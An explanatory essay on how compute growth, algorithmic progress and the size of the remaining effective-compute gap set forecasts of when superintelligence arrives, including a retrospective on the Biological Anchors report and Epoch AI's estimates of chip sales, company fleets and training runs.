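# Compute Growth, Algorithmic Progress and the Timing of Superintelligence

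## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. As far as anyone outside the leading AI companies knows, nobody has built it. Forecasts of its arrival rest largely on three trends: how fast the computing power behind AI grows, how much AI work the installed chips can run, and how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. People in the field call computing power "compute", and use the word for both the chips and the arithmetic they perform.

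Anyone who proposes a later date for superintelligence faces two questions about these trends. The first is whether a later date requires compute growth to slow. The second is what a forecaster should conclude if methods stop improving as quickly as they used to, both about the cause of that slowdown and about the date of superintelligence. The answers to both questions depend on terms that writers use differently, including "slow".

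### Which milestone

Writers on AI predict dates for different events, often under the same name. In late 2026 the newsletter thezvi used "superintelligence" both for an AI that can take over AI research and for one that can do every digital task, and added that careful people say which they mean.

A superhuman AI researcher can do all parts of AI research better than the best human researchers. This includes writing code and exercising research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Such a system could still qualify if it were very bad at other work, such as contract law. AI that can do all white-collar work has to match top human experts at nearly everything people do at a computer, including contract law. Superintelligence has to be far better than those experts.

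The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, has something close to a test for each:

- A superhuman AI researcher, dropped into a present-day AI company, would show research taste as good as that of a human staff who were all as skilled as the company's top researcher. It may use 1% of the company's compute for this, and it must also be able to do all the coding on 5%.
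- For white-collar work, the system would need to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of them at once. The project calls this Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.
- Superintelligence covers the same 95% of jobs at a higher standard. The AI must stand above the best human by twice the distance between the best human and the median professional.

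Nobody could run these thought experiments as written, but they make it easier to see when a definition has changed. In the AI Futures Project's earlier work, a superhuman AI researcher had to match a company's best researchers sped up 30 times and 30 times as numerous. The 2025 definition keeps the same name but requires only matching the best researchers as they are, so the old and new models give dates for different events.

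Survey answers are just as sensitive to wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. The gap seems odd, since such machines could presumably do the labor. Part of the explanation may be that people interpret the labor question as one about what employers will actually do. Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it enters widely used products, and when its effects on the economy or on security become measurable. Compute and algorithms most directly affect when the capability first exists.

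### How companies make and run a model

Nearly all leading systems begin with pretraining. Engineers take a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the network is called a base model.

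Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in text that engineers kept out of the training data, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Some writers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss (2 in this example) and carries the same information.

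Nobody expects a loss of zero, because real text is partly unpredictable, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says nobody knows how far above zero the lowest possible loss is. Loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI measures its models on its internal code, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of a company that uses different text.

A base model continues text, which is not enough to do a job. In reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, engineers give the model tasks and reward it for succeeding. A typical task is a math problem with a checkable answer. The model makes many attempts (hundreds to thousands, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh in *The sample efficiency black hole*), a grader marks them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce,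 so the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally.

Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. OpenAI instead emphasizes that pretraining creates the abilities and later techniques draw them out. Either way, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company can make a model far more capable without changing that loss.

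Running a trained model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the model generates its output one token at a time. Each token requires arithmetic, so a model that reasons at length before answering uses more compute per question than one that answers immediately. A company can also run many copies of a model at the same time. Inference capacity is how much work trained models can do at the same time on the available chips, so it depends on both the number of chips and the arithmetic each model needs.

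### Three uses for the same chips

A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. A data center's speed is a separate figure, measured in FLOPs per second. Chips that together perform 10^20 FLOPs per second for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, supply 10^26 FLOPs of training compute.

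Besides final training runs, AI companies use their chips for experiments. Researchers find better methods by training small models with a new method, comparing variants, and checking whether a technique that works at small scale also works at a larger one. The compute for these trials is called experiment compute, and it is easy to overlook because a released model's training total leaves it out. Most of the remaining compute goes to inference for customers, the company's own staff, and its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

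Companies could report this split. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every workload in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. The log would sort workloads into research and development, external inference, internal inference and monitoring. Experiments and final training runs would both count as research and development. Compute allocation is also one of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

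These uses of compute overlap. Much of reinforcement learning consists of the model generating attempts, which is technically inference but counts toward training compute. An AI agent that runs experiments for a researcher is using inference to do research. The world's stock of chips, one company's largest training run and the same company's experiment budget can also grow at different rates, so comparing two figures for "compute growth" requires knowing what each one measures.

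### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a company needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model to a certain level, and a year later its researchers have a method that reaches the same level with 1 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is the year's only improvement, algorithmic progress for the year is a factor of 3.

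Now let the company spend the original 3 × 10^25 FLOP again, this time with the new method. It gets a model as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP under the old method. That larger number is the effective compute of the new model:

effective compute = training compute × accumulated gains from algorithmic progress

Gains from successive years multiply. If another method halves the requirement the following year, the accumulated gain is 3 × 2 = 6, and a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 18 × 10^25 FLOP. An effective compute figure needs a starting year, because the gains are measured relative to that year's methods. It compares the actual training run with a hypothetical one that uses those older methods.

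"Algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because the definition includes better training data as well as better code. Dwarkesh thinks that data accounts for most of the recent improvement. Published estimates also differ in which stages of training they include. A 2024 analysis of language models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, counted gains from pretraining but not from anything that happens afterward. According to the same analysis, how much an innovation helps depends on the size of the model, so the factor of 3 in the example may not hold at every scale. A method that saves two thirds of the compute in a small run may save more or less in a large one.

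### Scores for finished models

Saying that two models have "the same level of capability" requires measuring capability, and no single test can do that for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models usually score near the top of a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) soon after its release. Researchers then write a harder one, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

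A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. It uses all the results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then share a scale, provided that enough other models link them. The units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 140 is more capable than one that scores 70, but not twice as capable in any useful sense. Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic uses an internal version called AECI.

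A model's pretraining loss does not fully determine its score on the capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A third OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

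A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The nonprofit evaluator METR has human experts do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

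The error ranges can be very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few harder tasks for it to fail. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that the horizon reflects real work at all.

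### A lower level and a lower growth rate

People use "slowdown" to mean either a one-time cut in compute or a lower growth rate. Suppose a company's research compute doubles every year. In the first case, the company gives up half of its compute in year 1 and then goes back to doubling. In the second, from the start its compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.

| Year | No slowdown | Level halved once, in year 1 | Growth factor of 1.5 |
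|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 225 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 338 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 506 |

After the one-time cut, the company has half of what it would otherwise have had in every year. With the lower growth rate, it has more than half for the first two years, but the share keeps shrinking and is below a third by year 4.

Proposals to slow AI down do not always make clear whether they would lower the level of research compute or its growth rate. Dean and Larsen illustrate theirs with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, which lowers the level by about 70%. If the company then keeps the share at 20% and buys chips at the old pace, its research compute grows at the old rate from that lower level. Some measures change neither. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a rule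 under which companies keep building as before but wait longer to release each new model. The public would get every model later, but capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

Algorithmic progress is defined as a growth rate, so past gains remain when it slows. If the yearly factor falls from 3 to 2, a given capability still needs only half as much compute at the end of the year as at the start. At a factor of 1, methods have stopped improving, and effective compute grows only as fast as training compute.

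## Turning growth rates into an arrival date

Compute growth and algorithmic progress together set how fast effective compute rises, so a forecaster can combine the two rates and ask how long they take to cover the distance that remains. That distance is the ratio between the effective compute superintelligence would need and the effective compute of today's largest training run. It is easiest to count in orders of magnitude, so that a ratio of 1,000 is a gap of three. The arrival date then comes from a division:

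years to arrival = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ (log₁₀ of yearly compute growth + log₁₀ of yearly algorithmic progress)

Base-10 logarithms convert yearly growth factors into orders of magnitude per year. Compute that grows 4x a year gains 0.602 orders of magnitude, and algorithmic progress of 3x a year adds 0.477. The total is 1.079 orders of magnitude a year, or 12x growth. If superintelligence is six orders of magnitude away, it will arrive in 6 ÷ 1.079 = 5.6 years.

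The gap of six is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. The growth factors are less arbitrary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between about 3x and 4x a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year, though its training compute may grow at a different rate.

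Here is the same division with one input changed at a time:

| Illustrative case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 6 | 4x | 3x | 5.6 |
| Slower compute growth | 6 | 2x | 3x | 7.7 |
| Slower algorithms | 6 | 4x | 1.5x | 7.7 |
| Larger gap | 8 | 4x | 3x | 7.4 |

The two slowdowns give the same date because only the product of the growth factors matters, and 2 × 3 and 4 × 1.5 both equal 6. A one-time cut delays arrival far less. If a company halves its training compute once and then resumes growing at 4x, the gap widens by 0.3 orders of magnitude, which adds a little over three months.

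### Delay without slower compute growth

Slower compute growth can delay superintelligence, but it is not the only possible cause of a delay. In two of the three late cases, compute grows at 4x a year the whole time. Faster algorithmic progress can also offset slower compute growth. If compute growth fell to 2x while algorithmic progress rose to 6x, the product would still be 12 and the date would not change.

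Slower algorithmic progress is the most obvious other route to a later arrival date. Even if algorithms stopped improving, compute growth of 4x a year would close a gap of six orders of magnitude in ten years. If compute stayed fixed and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, closing the gap would take 12.6 years.

If the gap is larger than the forecaster assumed, superintelligence will arrive later than predicted even if growth doesn't slow. No chart of compute or algorithms will reveal the mistake before the predicted date passes. At the base rates, each extra order of magnitude delays arrival by about eleven months. If effective compute grew only 2.5x a year, each would delay it by two and a half years.

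Effective compute might also convert poorly into useful ability. Researchers measure algorithmic gains with proxies such as pretraining loss or benchmarks, and some of the gain may not carry over to the work that matters. Suppose only three quarters of each measured order of magnitude carries over. Then AI companies need eight measured orders to get six useful ones, and arrival takes 7.4 years.

The last route is deliberate restraint. The division gives the year in which somebody *could* train a superintelligent system, but a company with enough chips and good enough methods might still hold off because a law forbids the training run or its own staff think it too dangerous. This delays arrival by however long the restraint lasts. Governments or companies could also limit chip purchases or research, which would lower one of the growth rates instead.

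A late arrival alone is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Three of the routes above give dates within four months of each other, so a forecaster has to look at the growth rates directly to tell them apart.

### Biological Anchors and where it went wrong

The best-known use of this method is old enough to check against later events. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to train transformative AI, usually defined as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution. This milestone is different from superintelligence and probably comes earlier, but the calculation is the same.

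The hard part was the gap. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked for quantities in biology that might indicate the size of the job. Most of the weight went to the idea that a transformative model would run on roughly as much computation as a human brain. Cotra allowed an extra factor of ten for human engineering being cruder than evolution, which gave about 10^16 FLOP for each second of the model's experience. The training requirement followed from this formula:

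training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the computation per second of experience. *H*, the "effective horizon", is the number of seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A model with *P* parameters needs *KP*^*α* pieces of feedback, where *K* and *α* come from experiments on how data needs grow with model size.

*H* was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research program might have to work for a year before getting feedback. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible, and the median compute requirement ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on the value of *H*.

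Of the three other anchors, one based the number of parameters on the size of the human genome. Another based the training requirement on the computation a brain performs while growing up (about 10^24 FLOP), and the last based it on the computation performed by all animal brains over evolution (about 10^41 FLOP). Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, notes that Cotra also assigned a 10% probability to all the anchors being far too low.

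The other side of the calculation was the compute that someone could afford. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the report's assumptions with those of forecasters in a tournament, lists its three components as hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra projected each one and calculated the probability that affordable compute would meet the requirement by a given year. The results, as the blogger Scott Alexander gives them in *Biological Anchors* (2022), were a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra had warned when sharing the draft that the numbers were "very much in flux".

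Four years later, Alexander (2026) revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and uses a 2025 review by John Crox to find the mistake. Crox compared the forecast with Epoch AI's figures for what had happened since 2020. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had not accounted for companies running their training for longer, which also added compute. The biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 1.3x a year when it was about 3x. Training compute grew 3.6x a year, which combined with algorithmic progress to raise effective compute 10.7x a year.

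GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which was 8 to 15 orders of magnitude below Cotra's neural-network medians. If compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithms improve 1.3x, closing that gap takes roughly 12 to 22 years, so arrival falls between 2032 and 2042. At the measured combined rate of 10.7x, it takes 8 to 15 years, so arrival falls between 2028 and 2035. Correcting the algorithmic growth rate alone, with the biological estimates unchanged, therefore shortens the wait by about a third. Both ranges are earlier than Cotra's median, partly because this example keeps growth constant, while Cotra expected the trends to level off eventually.

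Cotra got this number so wrong partly because, as the report acknowledges, Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of the model. There was also very little evidence. The main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They retrained later networks until each matched AlexNet's performance, and found that the compute required had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra then lowered that rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model.

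Even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. On a log scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the shortfall, and the rest comes from the AlexNet data. Alexander points to later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while many more remained to be found at the frontier.

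So the method did reasonably well on the trends with good data, and failed on the one where it had to use a single study to represent the whole field. For anyone reusing the formula, checking the source of its algorithmic figure is a higher priority than refining the estimate of compute growth.

### Later models with the same inputs

In 2023 Epoch AI published a simulation built on the same comparison. It counted transformative AI as achievable in the first year in which

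algorithmic efficiency × investment × FLOP per dollar > required FLOP

The last two terms on the left multiply to give training compute, so this restates the division from the start of the section as a threshold. Epoch AI replaced the biological anchors with an estimate based on how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. It then used the known relationship between compute and pretraining loss to estimate how much training would make the two hard to tell apart. Because another method might need less compute, Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper limit and lowered its estimates.

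The median was 2029, more than twenty years before Cotra's, but the uncertainty was enormous, with a 10% chance of a date after 2084. Part of that long tail comes from limits that Epoch AI placed on the trends. It capped spending on one training run at a certain share of the world economy, and it also capped algorithmic gains. In simulations that reach those limits before meeting the requirement, progress slows sharply and closing the remaining gap can take decades. A formula with constant growth rates has no such tail. This matters for a gap of ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, because twelvefold annual growth can't continue indefinitely.

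Epoch AI called its model extrapolative because it projects past trends without modeling their causes. It contrasted this with Tom Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy, a revision of Biological Anchors in which the trends affect each other.

Davidson replaced the single threshold with two levels of effective compute. At the lower level, AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, and at the higher level it can do all of them. The central estimate of the gap between them is four orders of magnitude. As AI crosses that gap, it takes over part of the work of designing chips and finding better algorithms, and investors put in more money because they see what AI can earn. Both effects raise the growth rates, so the last part of the gap closes faster than the first.

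According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (The original report's median was 2052, so the extra year presumably comes from a difference between versions.) Ten years is a large shift for one added mechanism. But Davidson had kept the rate of algorithmic progress about as low as Cotra's, and the result was still late by 2026 standards.

People who know this work well disagree about which mistake mattered more. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a discussion from December 2025, one participant agrees that the 2020 dates were too late but mainly blames the missing acceleration from AI itself. Alexander replies in effect that this can't explain the error so far, since AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by early 2026. Alexander seems right about 2020 to 2025. Algorithmic progress was already about 3x a year, mostly through human work, so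 a forecast that used 1.3x would have underestimated progress with or without a feedback loop. The missing acceleration matters more for later years.

### Whether anyone can know the size of the gap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the whole approach is unsound, even with accurate growth rates. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an imagined dialogue that begins with a real prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and expected human-level AI at about that time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

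According to Yudkowsky, the arrival date depends on three things. The first is computing power, which people can graph. The second is how quickly knowledge of AI improves, which is much harder to quantify. The third is how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge, and "about this we know almost nothing". Growing knowledge lowers the requirement while better hardware raises the supply, so the supply must eventually meet the requirement. But nobody can work out when that will happen from the growth in supply alone.

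Yudkowsky thinks the brain doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive, because it uses computation so differently from any machine. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thinks comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and chips use it.

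Part of this objection has weakened since 2021, because researchers now estimate the second quantity, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. But they measure how quickly the compute needed for existing AI abilities is falling. The formula requires the amount of compute needed for an ability that no system has yet, which these estimates don't provide.

One reply is that the anchors can usefully bound the date without giving it exactly. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, finds the report useful while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms of it. Treating the anchors as a bound answers some of what Yudkowsky says. If a crude, compute-heavy method would work by a certain year, a designer good enough to build a mind with less computation than a brain uses could only bring the date forward. But a bound based on the brain depends on the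 crude method working, and it fails if today's kind of training lacks something that more scale can't supply.

The same participant in the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* discussion defends compute-based forecasting more modestly, calling it the worst way to predict AI dates apart from all the others. Its central claim is that human technology lags behind nature's by a roughly similar factor across many fields, so the factor for minds can be guessed from the factor for other things. The participant accepts that this looks a bit crazy. The written support for it is an eight-page document, and they would like many more examples, including some from earlier decades, to see whether the lag stays constant. They still defend using the method because it "kinda sorta works" where the answer is already known.

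Alexander adds that the anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. The fit with past progress is evidence that more effective compute produces more ability, but the distance remaining is an impression. The retrospective could test Cotra's growth rates but not the size of the gap, because no one has closed it yet.

Uncertainty about the gap does matter less when growth is fast. Cotra's medians spanned seven orders of magnitude, and at the 12x a year of the base example, AI companies would cross that whole span in six and a half years. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec offers a similar defense. He argues that an error of even three orders of magnitude is only ten years of hardware progress, and widens his prediction to 2000–2020. That range also passed without the prediction coming true. A wide range helps only if the true requirement lies inside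 it, and on that point Yudkowsky's objection still holds. The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but a weaker reason to ignore the growth rates, which determine how much sooner or later the date becomes for any given gap.

### The assumption that the two rates are independent

The table near the start of this section changes one growth rate at a time, so in the row where compute growth falls to 2x, algorithmic progress stays at 3x. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so slower compute growth could slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of tasks AI can complete as proportional to growth in compute. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the 3x would become about 1.7x, and arrival would take 11.1 years instead of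 7.7. Conversely, AI that speeds up research would raise the rate of algorithmic progress without any change in compute growth.

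## Measuring how fast computing power is growing

The 4x compute growth in the base example is the growth of Anthropic's spending. The arrival formula really needs the growth of the largest training runs, which is one of four series that writers call "compute growth":

| Series | Recent growth | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5x a year since 2024 | Is the buildout slowing? |
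| Installed stock of chips | 2.6x in the latest year | How much AI work could the world run at once? |
| One company's fleet | About 4x a year at OpenAI, 2023–2025 | How much research and training can that company do? |
| Largest training run | About 5x a year since 2020, with few data points after early 2025 | When could someone train a model of a given size? |

Nearly all of these figures are estimates by Epoch AI, because chipmakers and AI companies publish few of their own.

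### Chips sold and chips installed

AI chips vary greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares how many 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that these are specifications on paper and that most of its estimates have a 90% range spanning about a factor of two.

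Counting chips alone would miss much of the growth in computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100 equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia's sales figures did not yet include any of its new Rubin chips. Quarters with Rubin sales will be a much better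 test of whether growth is slowing.

The installed stock of AI chips is roughly the sum of past sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two. The stock tripled during 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its growth at 2.6x a year.

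Because the stock accumulates, it keeps growing long after sales growth slows. The three illustrative cases below start from 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock tripled in 2025, about 13.3 million of them were sold that year.

| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5x a year | Sales growth drops to 1.5x a year | Sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
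| 2026 | 53 million (2.7x) | 40 million (2.0x) | 33 million (1.7x) |
| 2027 | 137 million (2.6x) | 70 million (1.8x) | 47 million (1.4x) |
| 2028 | 345 million (2.5x) | 115 million (1.6x) | 60 million (1.3x) |

In the last column, chipmakers sell no more computing power each year than they did in 2025, and the stock still triples in three years. Even if sales fell by half in 2026, the stock would grow by a third. In the middle column, sales growth drops at once, but the stock still doubles in the first year. Anyone who watches only the stock could therefore miss a slowdown for a year or two after it appears in sales. The stock is still the better guide to what AI companies can do in the meantime.

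The table does not account for chips that owners retire. Epoch AI doesn't either, because recent purchases make up most of the stock. This is reasonable while sales are growing quickly. If sales stayed flat for several years, old chips would become a larger share of the total, and eventually new chips would only replace retired ones.

### One company's fleet

The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, the five companies with the most AI compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, customers of cloud companies, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

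OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to track because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centers can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years while its electrical power grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

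The more recent figures are for spending, which is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x a year at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. How much compute this buys depends on prices. AI chips have historically offered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, which would turn 4x growth in spending into about 5x growth in compute. But the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. If Anthropic paid that much more for the same computing power, 4x growth in spending would buy only about 3x as much compute.

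The size of a company's fleet is also a poor measure of how many experiments its researchers can run. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, while Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's annual spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. These figures are not quite comparable, since the first measures the fleet at year-end and the second measures spending over the whole year. But OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to research and training in 2025 than in 2024, so its research compute probably grew more slowly than its fleet.

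The leading companies cannot keep increasing their share of the world's operating AI compute forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20%, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.6x a year, their share doubles in about a year and seven months.

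Once their share is that large, their fleets can grow only about as fast as the world's stock. To keep growing 4x a year, investment in chips and data centers would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. This seems the best reason to expect slower compute growth at the leading companies, because it doesn't depend on a crash, shortage or change of policy. Progress would not necessarily stop, since even flat investment would keep adding to the stock for years.

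### Training runs can shrink while fleets grow

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the training compute of the most notable AI models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010. But companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025, so the recent part of the trend is less certain.

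By 2025, the pretraining compute of a company's newest model was already an unreliable guide to how much compute the company had. Each of OpenAI's main models up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimated that it used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, and journalists wrote headlines declaring that scaling was dead.

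OpenAI had more compute than ever when it trained GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, it used less for the final run than it had for GPT-4.5 because it was concentrating on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had also been disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, with larger runs returning once OpenAI learned how to scale up post-training.

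Anthropic has since shown that, like OpenAI, it uses smaller runs. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and IT之家 reports that many took far less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said these included models that advanced the frontier. In a post quoted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

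Grok 4 used at least five times as much compute as those models. If the largest training run had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, more than 25 times what most of the year's Claude models used. Estimates of Anthropic's training compute based on that trend would therefore have been much too high. Compute estimates that are too high also overstate how much of recent models' improvement came from larger runs and understate how much came from better methods.

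The largest training runs may still be growing, despite the disclosure. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and other companies may have trained larger models. The disclosure also covers only models that Anthropic has released, and 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. A larger run no longer reliably produces a better model, so even a correct figure for the largest run may be a poor guide to the best model. A total of 10^26 FLOP, which some laws use as a threshold, is equally uninformative here.

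Anthropic had enough chips for larger runs than these. If an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second and a training run achieves 30% of that, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. In practice a company would use a small part of its fleet for several weeks, but a run of that size would still take up very little of Anthropic's computing capacity.

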